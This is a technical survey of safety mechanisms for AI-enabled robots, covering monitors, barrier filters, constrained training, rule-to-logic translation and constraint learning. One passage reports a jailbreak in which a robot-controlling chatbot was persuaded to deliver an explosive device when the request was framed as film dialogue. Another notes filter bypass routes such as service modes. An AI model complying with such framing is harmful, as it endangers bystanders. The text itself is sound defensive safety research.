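Halos, the safety system that Nvidia presented for robots in 2026, is an industrial example of a separate safety layer. According to Business Report, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, Nvidia wants humanoid robots to work close to people in warehouses and factories, and eventually in homes. Halos combines computers on the robot, sensors outside it, and software that continuously evaluates the surroundings. If one part assesses the situation incorrectly, another can intervene or override its decision.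 Halos also covers testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it adapts methods from Nvidia's work on self-driving cars.

The external sensors are the most interesting part of this design. A filter that uses only the robot's own camera cannot react to a child hidden behind a laundry cart, however good its mathematics, but a camera on the corridor ceiling may show the child clearly. The safety system then depends on the building, so a hospital would have to install and maintain sensors wherever the robot goes. Business Report describes Nvidia's plans but gives no failure rates.

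### Monitors for rules about order

Some constraints depend on what happened earlier. A gripper above a clean surface is in the same position whether or not the tool it holds has been sanitised, so a barrier function of position cannot distinguish the two cases. A monitor can, because it keeps track of earlier events. Tsai and colleagues mention SafeManip, a benchmark for robot arms that includes the rule "do not touch the clean surface until the tool is sanitised". In linear temporal logic the rule is ¬touch W sanitised, which a program can convert into a monitor with two states. The monitor starts in "locked", where it rejects any action that touches the surface. Once the tool is confirmed to be sanitised, it moves to "open", where it accepts such actions.

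| Step | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the tool | Locked | Accept | Locked |
| 2 | Touch the clean surface | Locked | Reject | Locked |
| 3 | Sanitise the tool | Locked | Accept | Open |
| 4 | Touch the clean surface | Open | Accept | Open |
| 5 | Lay the tool in a used tray | Open | Accept | Open |
| 6 | Touch the clean surface | Open | Accept | Open |

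The monitor works correctly throughout, but the robot contaminates the surface at step 6 because the rule ends once someone has sanitised the tool, even if the tool is contaminated again. The engineer probably meant G(contaminated → (¬touch W sanitised)), which applies again after every contamination. The corrected monitor still has two states, but step 5 now moves it back to "locked", so it rejects step 6. Tracing a few short sequences like this is an easy way to find out what a formula permits. A delivery robot that has carried a box out of an isolation room could use the same state machine for "do not enter the sterile store until someone has disinfected the robot".

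A planner can run a whole plan through the monitor before the robot moves. This check would show that "pick up, touch, sanitise" fails at the second step, and the planner could then reorder the actions. During execution, the monitor should change state only on evidence that the event happened, because a robot can complete its cleaning routine with an empty bottle of disinfectant. SafeManip takes this evidence directly from its simulator, which always holds the true state of the tool. Tsai and colleagues note that the evidence would be much harder to obtain on a physical robot. They describe Safety Chip, which rejects unsafe high-level actions during operation but also assumes that its state information is correct.

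Monitors of this kind need named actions. A planner that picks skills from a list outputs a name such as "touch the clean surface" before the robot acts, but a VLA outputs only motor commands. One solution is to connect the monitor to the motion filter. Until the monitor allows contact with the clean surface, the filter treats the surface as a forbidden zone with its own barrier function. During that time, the filter also stops an arm that drifts towards the surface during another task.

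### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind these methods all show that the robot never violates the constraint if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the motion model is correct. HJ reachability can account for a slippery floor only if the engineer included a large enough disturbance in the model. Simplex has the same weakness because engineers verified its trusted controller using a model of the floor.

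The constraint also has to be correct, as results from AEGIS show. A VLM first names the one object most likely to get in the arm's way. An object detector finds it in the image, depth cameras supply its shape, and the program wraps it in an ellipsoid for the barrier function to use. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the object, provided that these steps are accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both gripper and object. In their benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the share without any collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, but nearly a third still contained one. The researchers attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the VLM picked the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the program discarded depth points that belonged to it. Such errors violate the proof's conditions, so the collisions they caused don't contradict it.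 The proof and the filter also covered only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

The constraint must also allow for delay. If half a second passes between a hazard coming into view and the first braking force, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 1. Ravichandran and colleagues make a related assumption for CORE, where the barrier function h changes as the VLM interprets new images. They assume that an update never changes the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. If the VLM recognises a wet-floor sign only when the robot is already in the water, h jumps from positive to negative, and forward invariance gives no guarantee for a robot that is already outside the safe set. The assumption is too weak for a robot that can't stop instantly, because the sign has to enter the constraint at least a braking distance before the water.

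Finally, every command to the motors must pass through the filter. Tsai and colleagues assume that the parts of the robot that pursue the task may fail but cannot bypass the safety mechanism. A service mode that lets a technician drive the robot by joystick may be such a bypass. Write access to the filter's settings is another, because a planner that can delete a forbidden zone from the map can send the robot there without the filter stopping it.

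### Separate layers or trained-in safety

A filter corrects the actions of a policy that may not account for safety itself. Researchers disagree about how much engineers should rely on filters and how much they should train the policy to be safe.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a safety layer separate from the model. However well developers train a model, it will meet situations its training did not cover, and if it then proposes something dangerous, nothing inside it will keep the proposal from reaching the motors. The worst accidents are also rare in training data, so the model learns least about them. A separate layer lets engineers test, audit and update the safety mechanism without retraining the policy. The paper calls for a decision gate that checks the meaning of plans and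 an action gate that checks motor commands.

The paper's main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer instead sets a larger keep-out distance of 1.0 metre for a burn hazard, compared with 0.3 metres for a collision alone. The action gate enforces this distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. The paper reports no experiment in which two gates outperform one.

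Deliberate manipulation is another reason for a separate check. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, Science Robotics, 2026) argues that robots need layered safeguards because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. In one case, researchers persuaded a chatbot that controlled a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue, according to a University of Pennsylvania summary, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (GRASP Lab, 2026). The chatbot's manufacturer had trained or instructed it to refuse such requests. A collision filter would not have stopped the delivery, because a robot can deliver a bomb without hitting anyone. *Beyond alignment* recommends explicit written rules and safety training data as well as checks at several stages.

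*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example of trained-in safety, trained a VLA by trial and error to find and pick up objects in simulated houses. At each step, the robot received a penalty of 1 if it hit something that could damage it. It also received a penalty of 1 for moving one unrelated object too far, or 2 for moving two or more too far. The training maximised task success while keeping the average total penalty per run below a limit. It did this by subtracting the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The weight rose when the average exceeded the limit and fell when it stayed below.

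By its own measure, SafeVLA reduced the cost by an average of 83.58% across all three tasks. In the task of finding an object, the average cost per run was 1.9, compared with 12.4 for a version of the same model trained only to succeed, and the success rate was slightly higher, at 86.5% rather than 82.2%. A version with a fixed penalty for violations did worse than SafeVLA on both, with a cost of 4.8 and a success rate of 75%. SafeVLA's cost was also no higher in runs where the robot failed its task, whereas a policy trained only for success tended to do the most damage when it was failing.

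However, a limit on the average cost is a weak constraint, because a limit of 1 per run permits 99 perfect runs and one run with a cost of 100. Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit, and the policy adjusted to it. With a limit five times as high, the cost was about five times as high and the success rate was 86.8% instead of 82.2%. In effect, the developer chooses how many violations to accept in return for more completed tasks. A hospital would not want to make that trade when the violation is a collision with a patient. The first version of the paper concludes that real-world use will need external measures such as physical barriers or filters.

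In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to remove the trade-off by bringing reachability into training. A neural network learns an approximate value function from images, using safety margins that come from a VLM's ratings of each frame. Training rewards only task progress when the network rates the situation as recoverable, and only the return to safety otherwise. Averaged over five test environments, the safety cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The finished policy runs without a filter, which Tayal and Nambi present as an advantage. But they acknowledge that the learned function contains errors from limited data and from the VLM, and they claim measured improvements without a guarantee. The results therefore support using reachability in training, but they do not show that the robot can do without a filter.

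A policy that learns by trial and error has to violate safety constraints during training to learn from the violations. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves these trials into a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action and how likely a collision would be. This avoids breaking real objects, but the policy can only learn about accidents that the video model can predict.

There are still good arguments for training, because a filter can only enforce constraints that have been specified and does not improve the policy behind it. It can even make the policy's task harder. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions rare in the VLA's training data, such as high above the table, where the VLA behaved erratically. The filter still raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then got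 in its way. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

More generally, Sinha and colleagues consider it a misconception that engineers can add safety after building a capable robot, and they describe safeguards during operation as a final, complementary layer. When a planner and a controller represent the world differently or run at different speeds, the combination can behave dangerously even if each part works as intended. A safeguard for a robot that does many kinds of tasks would also have to assess safety across all of them. In practice this means another large model, which Kim, Chen and colleagues concede may not be independent of the robot's policy. If the policy and the safeguard each miss 1 wet-floor sign in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same sign once in 10,000 cases. If they were trained on the same pictures and miss the same signs, both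 still miss 1 in 100, and the safeguard adds delay without reducing these errors.

The two camps therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kim, Chen and colleagues want policies to learn not to propose actions that the gates will reject, and Zhang and colleagues want filters around their trained policy. It is still an open question whether a hospital should rely on the filter or the trained policy when the two disagree. There is a stronger case for the filter when an engineer can write the constraint as a distance, a speed or an order of events. People can name the conditions that cause its errors and test them one at a time. A filter can also start keeping the robot out of a newly closed ward the same afternoon, whereas a trained policy would need new training and would still obey only most of the time. A filter can't protect against hazards that nobody has specified,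 but training may make the robot more careful in general.

Experiments do not yet show how much each approach contributes. SafeVLA's cost per run and AEGIS's share of collision-free episodes come from different robots, tasks and definitions of harm, so they cannot be used to rank the two methods. A survey of robot arms by Kim, Park and colleagues, covering work up to April 2026, found little evidence for safety built into policies, but also weak formal guarantees for long tasks that involve contact with objects. A more informative experiment would test the same VLA on the same tasks with constrained training, with a filter, and with both.

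## Translating plain-language rules into formal constraints

An infection-control nurse may know exactly where a contaminated robot must not go without knowing any temporal logic. She can write the rule in plain language, and a language model can translate it into a formula that monitors and filters can enforce. The model only has to preserve the meaning of her rule, not decide what is safe.

### From a sentence to a formula

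Suppose the nurse writes, "After entering the isolation ward, do not enter the kitchen until you have been disinfected." The program first needs three propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step: *ward* (the robot is in the isolation ward), *kitchen* (it is in the kitchen) and *disinfected* (it has just been disinfected).

The next step is to choose the operators. "Do not enter the kitchen until" becomes ¬kitchen W disinfected, with the weak "until", as in the wet-floor rule. "After entering" makes this a consequence of being in the ward, and because the rule applies to every visit, the whole formula needs an "always":

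G(ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected))

The definitions of the propositions matter as much as the operators. If *disinfected* meant "staff have disinfected the robot today", a disinfection at eight in the morning would lift the ban for a visit to the ward at noon. *Ward* is true throughout the visit, so the ban restarts at every step inside, and a disinfection halfway through does not count. It would count if *ward* meant "the robot has just entered the ward". The nurse's sentence is unclear about whether a disinfection during the visit should count, so somebody has to ask her.

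Finally, an engineer links each proposition to a sensor test. For *ward* and *kitchen*, the program can compare the robot's estimated position with the room outlines on its map. If the estimate may be off by 20 centimetres, the program should treat a robot on the threshold as inside. For *disinfected*, the program can use a signal from the disinfection station that a full cycle has finished.

*From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) outlines a navigation system that puts rules that don't involve timing, such as staying 2 metres from trees, into the map as areas of high cost, so it only has to monitor those that do, such as leaving grass within 5 seconds of entering it. People translate the rules by hand, and the paper assumes they do so correctly.

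### Safety Chip and its successor

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that automatically translates plain-language rules into formulas. It first replaces the objects in a rule with placeholders, so "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". GPT-4 translates this pattern into a formula, and the program puts the objects back. The placeholders let the model reuse one pattern for many objects. An expert checks the formulas, and the program combines them into an automaton that monitors the robot. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the robot could still satisfy all the rules afterwards. If not, it blocks the action, and a language model explains the violation to the planner, which tries again.

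The researchers tested Safety Chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. These are the results for constraints on both rooms and objects:

| Planner | Task success | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

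The 100% was almost guaranteed, because experts had corrected the formulas and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The more informative third row shows that, without the expert check, mistranslations lowered the share of safe runs by 6 percentage points and task success by 10. In a simpler test, with rules only about the order of visiting rooms, the drops were 16 and 22 points.

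Yang and colleagues also gave a four-legged robot up to ten constraints. When the constraints were only in its prompt, the planner obeyed them in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints and in none with more than five. Safety Chip again reached 100%, assuming the checked formulas contained no mistranslation. These results are for 2023 language models, but the division of work between translator, expert and monitor has lasted. Later systems such as RoboGuard also use a language model to adapt general rules to the robot's surroundings.

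*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the expert's check with a vote. A language model paraphrases the instruction 20 times, and a second model writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase. SELP groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and uses the formula from the largest group. During planning, it sets the probability of any action that would violate the formula to zero, so the planner has to choose another. SELP's safety rate was 10.8% better than that of earlier planners in drone navigation and 20.4% better in tabletop manipulation.

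The argument for voting over repeated translations is that if the model is right more than half the time, the correct formula will usually win a majority. This works well when the errors differ from one translation to the next, but if a rule's wording leads the model to the same mistake each time, the wrong formula wins.

### Numbers, units and ReasonSTL

Language models also sometimes make mistakes when converting the quantities in a rule. For example, "Within two minutes of leaving the ward, slow to 2 kilometres per hour" requires converting the time to 120 seconds and the speed to about 0.56 metres per second. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to pass such calculations to small programs that convert durations, convert units, do arithmetic and find differences between times. The model inserts the results into a signal temporal logic formula, which it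 writes as a tree to make clear which parts belong together.

ReasonSTL uses Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers without sending its requirements to an outside company. The model learned by trial and error, earning rewards for the final formula and for each correct intermediate step. If the final formula was wrong, a correct step earned only half its reward, and steps after the first error earned nothing. The model therefore earned little for converting units correctly in a formula that had the wrong meaning.

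For testing, Ye and colleagues created STL-Bench, a set of 28,880 requirements with reference formulas. The requirements are in English or Chinese and come from six engineering fields, including robotics, and 73% of them need some calculation. A program counted a translation as correct only if it matched the reference formula. For three of the models, people also judged the meaning of 100 translations per language. A further test used about 200 requirements that people had written without templates.

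| Model | Exact match, English | Exact match, Chinese | Human judgement, English | Human judgement, Chinese | Hand-written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 47% | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| ReasonSTL without reasoning or tools | 42% | 33% | – | – | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 27% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 27% | 53% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 19% | – | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 19% | – | – | – |
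| Qwen3-4B before training | 7% | 9% | – | – | – |

ReasonSTL's large lead in exact matches almost disappears when people judge the meaning, partly because the scoring program rejects harmless differences, such as "rotational speed" for "rpm". By human judgment, the small model does about as well as much larger ones, but all three models that people judged got about half the requirements wrong. On DeepSTL, an older test without annotated calculations, the version of ReasonSTL without tools scored 81%, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.7.

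The reference formulas contain errors too. One requirement was for a robot arm to stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but its reference formula allowed only 5 millimetres in each direction. Ye and colleagues describe ReasonSTL as a drafting assistant whose formulas experts should review.

Other tests give very different error rates. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. On average, single attempts were correct 63% of the time for the worst model, GPT-5 mini, and 83% for the best, GPT-5.2. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, and 28% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference versions. These figures depend too much on the choice of requirements to predict how often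 a model would mistranslate a hospital's rules.

### STeP: from the formula to the robot's motion

STeP, which Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed for robot arms, uses the translated formula both to plan the motion and to check it. Suppose the instruction is to put a sample tube in a rack within 20 seconds and keep the arm 10 centimetres away from a laptop. A VLM (GPT-5.4 in the experiments) writes one formula for the whole task. A program then divides the formula into stages, such as picking up the tube and placing it, and includes the laptop rule in every stage so that the division doesn't drop it.

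The VLM must choose propositions, such as "grasped" or "placed", from a fixed library in which each one already has a test. It therefore cannot use a condition the robot can't measure, but a rule that needs a new kind of condition can't be translated until someone extends the library. Ten times a second, the controller predicts the next 1.6 seconds of motion. It looks for motor commands that follow the planned path and raise the formula's robustness score. If the robot breaks a safety rule or misses a deadline, the monitor sends the VLM a report of which requirement failed, when and by how much, and the VLM writes a new plan.

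The researchers built a test set called LIBERO-Constrained by adding requirements to simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot arms. Of its 49 tasks, 23 have spatial constraints, 8 have logical ones such as a fixed order, 11 have timing constraints, and 7 combine several kinds. One baseline was SmolVLA, a small VLA that received the instruction directly. The other, VLM-MPC-Cost, was a version of STeP in which the VLM wrote a cost function for the controller instead of a logical formula.

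Task success means the robot completed the basic task, whether or not it broke a constraint. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot broke at least one constraint. Safe success means the robot completed the task without breaking any constraints.

| System | Task success | Violation rate | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| VLM-MPC-Cost | 27% | 55% | 20% |
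| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

(The paper's introduction gives SmolVLA's violation rate as 66%, but the results for the four kinds of constraint average 53%.)

A low violation rate can be misleading without the other two measures, because a robot that makes little progress has fewer opportunities to break a rule. On the combined tasks, SmolVLA and STeP both had a violation rate of 14%, but SmolVLA completed none of the tasks and STeP completed 86%.

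STeP's safe success rate was 100% for logical constraints, 74% for spatial ones and 73% for timing ones. Deadlines are difficult because the controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead. It can wait if it is early but can do little to catch up if it is late. The results don't separate violations caused by a wrong formula from those caused by poor execution of a correct one.

STeP also had an advantage over SmolVLA because it read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, while SmolVLA worked from images. VLM-MPC-Cost is the better comparison for judging the value of the formula, but it failed at most of the basic tasks, which partly explains its low safe success.

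In trials on a real UR3e robot arm, STeP used a camera to locate objects. The tasks involved avoiding certain areas, sorting objects, sharing a workspace and handling fragile items. STeP had a higher safe success rate than VLM-MPC-Cost in all four categories, and the largest gain was 45 percentage points, for fragile items. The trials did not include a VLA.

On the standard LIBERO benchmark, STeP succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 87% for SmolVLA and 97% for the VLA π0.5. But when the researchers moved the objects or changed the tasks, STeP succeeded in 54% to 89% of runs in five of six settings, where no other system exceeded 38%. In the sixth, it succeeded in only 16%. Torshizi and colleagues suspect that the changed instructions there called for a different goal, such as "turn on" instead of "open", which the VLM can easily get wrong.

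### Typical mistranslations

Small changes to the formula for the nurse's rule alter what the robot may do. Each run in the table below starts at the charging station, and the robot stays at the last place listed.

| Translation | Ward, then kitchen | Ward, disinfection, kitchen | Ward, then laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: G(ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected)) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
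| Missing "always": ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wrong scope: G((ward → ¬kitchen) W disinfected) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban turned into a goal: G(ward → (¬kitchen U disinfected)) | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Without "always", the formula applies only if the robot is in the ward at the first step. ReasonSTL made this mistake with a rule for pointing an antenna. Part of the rule required that, for 120 seconds, whenever the antenna's angle exceeded 0.8 degrees, it had to fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The model left this requirement outside the "always", so the formula checked it only at the start.

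The third formula has its brackets in the wrong place, so it only forbids the robot from being in the ward and the kitchen at once, which is impossible anyway. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their automatic checks and found that 41% had scope errors. Another 28% confused "until" with related operators.

The fourth formula uses the strong "until", so the robot must get disinfected even if it has no reason to enter the kitchen. An illustration in the Safety Chip paper has the same problem, because under its formula for the pie and the fish, a robot that leaves both alone breaks the rule. The paper's later examples use the weak "until".

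Permissions with exceptions are also easy to mistranslate. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed manual override except under two conditions. The models often wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one of them does hold. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. A rule such as "The robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm" is prone to the same mistake.

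### Checks on a translation

Grammar-constrained output prevents the crudest errors. As the model writes, a program blocks any word that would make the formula ungrammatical. With a fixed vocabulary, it can also block propositions outside that vocabulary. All four formulas in the table would pass, because they are grammatical.

A logic checker can then look for formulas that no run can satisfy or that every run satisfies. In Quansah and Bonnah's system, grammar and logic checks together caught 28.4% of the wrong translations. The formulas with the missing "always" and the wrong scope would pass this check, because the logic alone allows a robot to start in the ward or be in two rooms at once. If an engineer adds the facts that the robot starts elsewhere and that the rooms don't overlap, the checker can prove that neither formula forbids anything.

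Comparing several translations catches errors that the model makes only some of the time. The program tests the formulas for logical equivalence, so two that look different can still match. If two formulas are not equivalent, the program can construct a run that one allows and the other forbids. For the correct formula and the one with the strong "until", that run could be "ward, then laboratory", and the nurse can decide whether the rule should allow it.

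But agreement between repeated translations is weak evidence that they are correct. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate requirements into signal temporal logic several times. They found that 77.8% were wrong when the translations disagreed and 37.5% were wrong when they agreed.

Translating the formula back into plain language can expose some of these consistent errors. A model that sees only the formula describes it in words, and a person or another model compares the description with the original rule. The model should describe the formula with the strong "until" as "after visiting the isolation ward, the robot must be disinfected, and it must stay out of the kitchen until then". The nurse could then notice that she never asked for the robot to be disinfected.

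Automatic comparison is less reliable. Wang and colleagues used back-translation to score pairs of translations, one right and one wrong. The wrong one received the more suspicious score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining this score with a comparison of repeated translations raised the rate to 71%. The combination reached 92% for a different logic, with a translator trained for that logic.

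A system can also decline to translate a sentence when its confidence is low. Wang and colleagues set a threshold so that, on average, at most 10% of all sentences would produce a formula that was both accepted and wrong. The system accepted 34.7% of the sentences. Because the 10% is a share of all sentences, as many as 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong, which is far too many to enforce without review. The limit also holds only for sentences similar to those used to set the threshold. With easier or harder sentences, the rate rose to as much as 15%. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds the formula step by step and asks a stronger model or the user for help when a step is uncertain, which avoids some refusals.

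People who can't read logic can check a formula most easily by looking at example runs. Asking "May the robot go straight from the isolation ward to the kitchen?" exposes the missing "always" and the wrong scope. The examples have to be well chosen. All four formulas allow the run with a disinfection before the kitchen, so a nurse who saw only that run would approve any of them. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline, but they did not test whether it helps users find errors.

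### Faithful translations of bad rules

All these checks compare the formula with the nurse's sentence, so they cannot reveal that she forgot the linen store, or that disinfecting the outside of the robot does nothing about a contaminated box inside it. The translations would all match, and the back-translation would reproduce her own rule. The example runs would not help either, because a program that constructs them from the formula can use only the ward, the kitchen and disinfection. The survey of robot arms by Kim and colleagues lists omitted constraints among the faults that can make an otherwise plausible execution unsafe.

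A rule can also be wrong rather than incomplete. If the hospital moves its isolation ward and nobody updates the map, the robot will apply the ward's rule to what is now an office. To find such errors, somebody has to check the rule against outside information, such as the hospital's current floor plan or its records of past contamination.

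## Learning constraints from demonstrations and failures

A nurse may forget to mention the linen store in her rule, even though porters avoid it whenever they push a cart out of the isolation ward. A program could infer the missing constraint from records of the porters' routes. This is called inverse constraint learning. Other programs learn from recordings of failures, which helps with accidents such as spills that are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula.

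### Inferring a constraint from a detour

The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) first needs to be given what the demonstrators want apart from safety, such as a short route. If a careful demonstrator did not take a path that would have served that goal better, that path must break some constraint.

People don't always take the cheapest path, so Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with probabilities. If length is the only cost, their model is

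P(path) = e^(−length) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−length) over all permitted paths. Suppose porters can reach the laboratory through a side passage 4 units long or a main corridor 6 units long. If both are open, a porter takes the main corridor with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. One such detour proves little, but the probability that ten porters all make it independently is 0.12¹⁰, about 6 in 10 billion. If a hidden constraint closes the side passage, the main corridor is the only path left, and the probability of the same ten choices is 1. The constraint therefore explains the detours far better.

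The strength of this conclusion depends on how much porters care about distance, which is represented by the unit of length. Doubling the unit makes the paths 2 and 3 units long and raises the probability of ten detours to about 2 in a million. In a test with people, Scobee and Sastry estimated this sensitivity by first recording how the participants crossed an empty floor.

Many constraints are usually possible, and the most likely one rules out the paths to which the model assigns the highest probability, without ruling out any path that somebody took. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time, on a place, an action or a feature of the environment, and stops when another would hardly improve the fit. In the test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the algorithm divided into squares about 30 centimetres wide. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle,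 but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and also ruled out three free squares.

In a simulation, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and few demonstrators would have moved that way even without the ban. Demonstrations reveal a constraint only where obeying it forces the demonstrator to choose a worse option. If the linen store isn't on the way to anywhere, the porters' routes provide no evidence that it is off limits. The method also requires demonstrations without violations, so if one porter cuts through the side passage, the program can't learn that the passage is off limits.

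### Prohibitions, preferences and habits

Maximum likelihood alone favours too many bans. Suppose the side passage is closed and two corridors of equal length remain. If ten porters all use the eastern one, the model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,024 without a ban. Banning the western corridor raises the probability to 1, even if the porters are just following a habit. Without some limit, the constraint that fits best forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. One remedy is to stop early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

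A preference can also look like a prohibition. Suppose the side passage smells, and porters dislike it as much as 4 extra units of walking. Its total cost is then 8, so each porter takes the main corridor with probability 0.88, and all ten do so with probability 0.28. Under a ban, that probability would be 1, less than four times as high, so ten detours are only weak evidence that the passage is banned rather than disliked. The difference matters when a stretcher blocks the main corridor, because the robot may then use the side passage if people merely dislike it, but not if it is closed for safety.

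According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods generally deal with this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrators' goals are known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest of their behavior. To use such a method in a hospital, an engineer would have to know every reason for the porters' behavior except the safety ones.

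Demonstrations of several tasks help identify constraints, because a corridor that porters avoid on the way to the laboratory may be their normal route to the pharmacy. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that looks for one constraint that fits all the tasks. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best behaviour that the current constraint allows for each task, then changes the constraint to penalise whatever this behaviour includes and the demonstrations don't.

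They tested the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot with ten tasks in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators were penalized for doing so, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were. From a single task, it learned false walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze. The demonstrators were programs trained with the true walls, so their routes were probably more consistent than those of porters.

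Ten tasks were enough for this maze, but Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that identifying an arbitrary constraint exactly takes as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action. The constraint must also restrict every one of those behaviours. A small grid of 81 squares with eight possible moves would require 648 behaviours. The researchers consider exact identification too strong a goal. They show instead that with enough training tasks, the average violation stays low on new tasks of the same kind, though this gives little assurance about unusual tasks.

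### Learning what a spill looks like

Nobody can easily write a formula for "the sample rack is about to tip over", but almost anyone can recognise a photograph of a rack that has fallen. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such pictures to build a latent safety filter. It involves four steps:

1. **World model.** One neural network, the encoder, compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
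2. **Failure classifier.** People mark the recorded images in which the failure has happened. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give positive values for safe images and negative values for failures, so it replaces a hand-written margin function.
3. **Reachability.** A third network learns the value function V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}, where z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. As in ordinary reachability analysis, a negative V means that the failure is no longer avoidable.
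4. **Filtering.** A learned safety policy takes over if the proposed action would bring V too close to zero.

Suppose a robot arm has jerked an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.6. But even the best next action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, so V is min{0.6, −0.3} = −0.3, and a spill is already inevitable. The third network learns these values by trial and error inside the world model, so this stage requires no more real spills.

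The method was first tested on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Of the 250 starting states from which a collision was avoidable, the latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, kept the car safe in 240. A filter given the exact position did so in 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a ban on contact would have been too restrictive. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. In 50 runs, the filter reduced the rate of falls from 36% to 20%, and every run without a fall ended in a successful lift. Another filter, which estimated the risk of a violation, reduced the rate to 22%,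 but only with a threshold so strict that the robot left 70% of its tasks unfinished.

The third experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. The researchers deliberately trained one policy to lift the bag by the wrong end, and it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

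The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the world model had only learned how the softer Skittles bags move. A filter for specimen bags could therefore stop working when the hospital changes its supplier, even if the new bags look similar.

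### One filter for many written constraints

A latent filter covers only the failures that its classifier has learned, and each new constraint requires a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tries to avoid this by giving one filter the constraint as text. Part of a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model converts the text, the camera images and the arm's position into a single latent state, so the same scene can have one value for "avoid the milk box" and another for "avoid the wine bottle".

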